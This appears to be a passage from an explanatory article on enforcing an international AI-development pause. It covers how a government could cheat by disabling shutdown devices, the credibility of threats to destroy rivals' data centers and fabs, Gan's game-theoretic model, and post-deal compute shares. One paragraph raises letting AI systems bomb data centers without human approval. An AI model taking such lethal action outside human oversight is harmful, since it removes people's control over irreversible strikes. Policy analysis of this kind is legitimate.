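A government planning to cheat could try to stop its rival from destroying its data centers fast enough. It could secretly disable the shutdown devices, prepare to disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Banning its armed forces from the surrounding region would help. The arrangement becomes more complicated once a third power can develop dangerous AI. If Europe had some data centers near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and China and Europe could even cheat together.

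Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centers. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. Here it would discourage enforcement, because if China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own. China would also fall from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much, while the United States could keep whatever it had learned by cheating. China might prefer to race unless its leaders were still convinced that a race would probably end in disaster, and both leaders and public opinion can change over ten years.

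The destruction would also have to include fabs and, by the scenario's 2030s, the robots that could rebuild them, because otherwise the cheater could soon replace its chips. Forethought concludes that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As a possible remedy, it suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy the sites while both countries were keeping the deal.

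Gan's agreement relies on a milder response, in which the other country restarts its own AI program. A government has more reason to carry out this threat, because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6. Even this threat can fail if a race looks too dangerous. When Gan replaces the probabilities he chose with the much higher risks from his simulations, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race. Because the follower knows this, monitoring cannot deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1. It ends in month 10.4, when monitoring has become too expensive.

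A shorter pause with less chip production would need much less destruction. After two years of continued growth, about 84 percent of the world's compute would date from after the deal, and governments would have to destroy or disable that share to return to the old stock. If factories had finished only the chips already in production, the share would be about 29 percent. Governments could store those chips under joint control instead of installing them in data centers, so disabling them would not interrupt any services.
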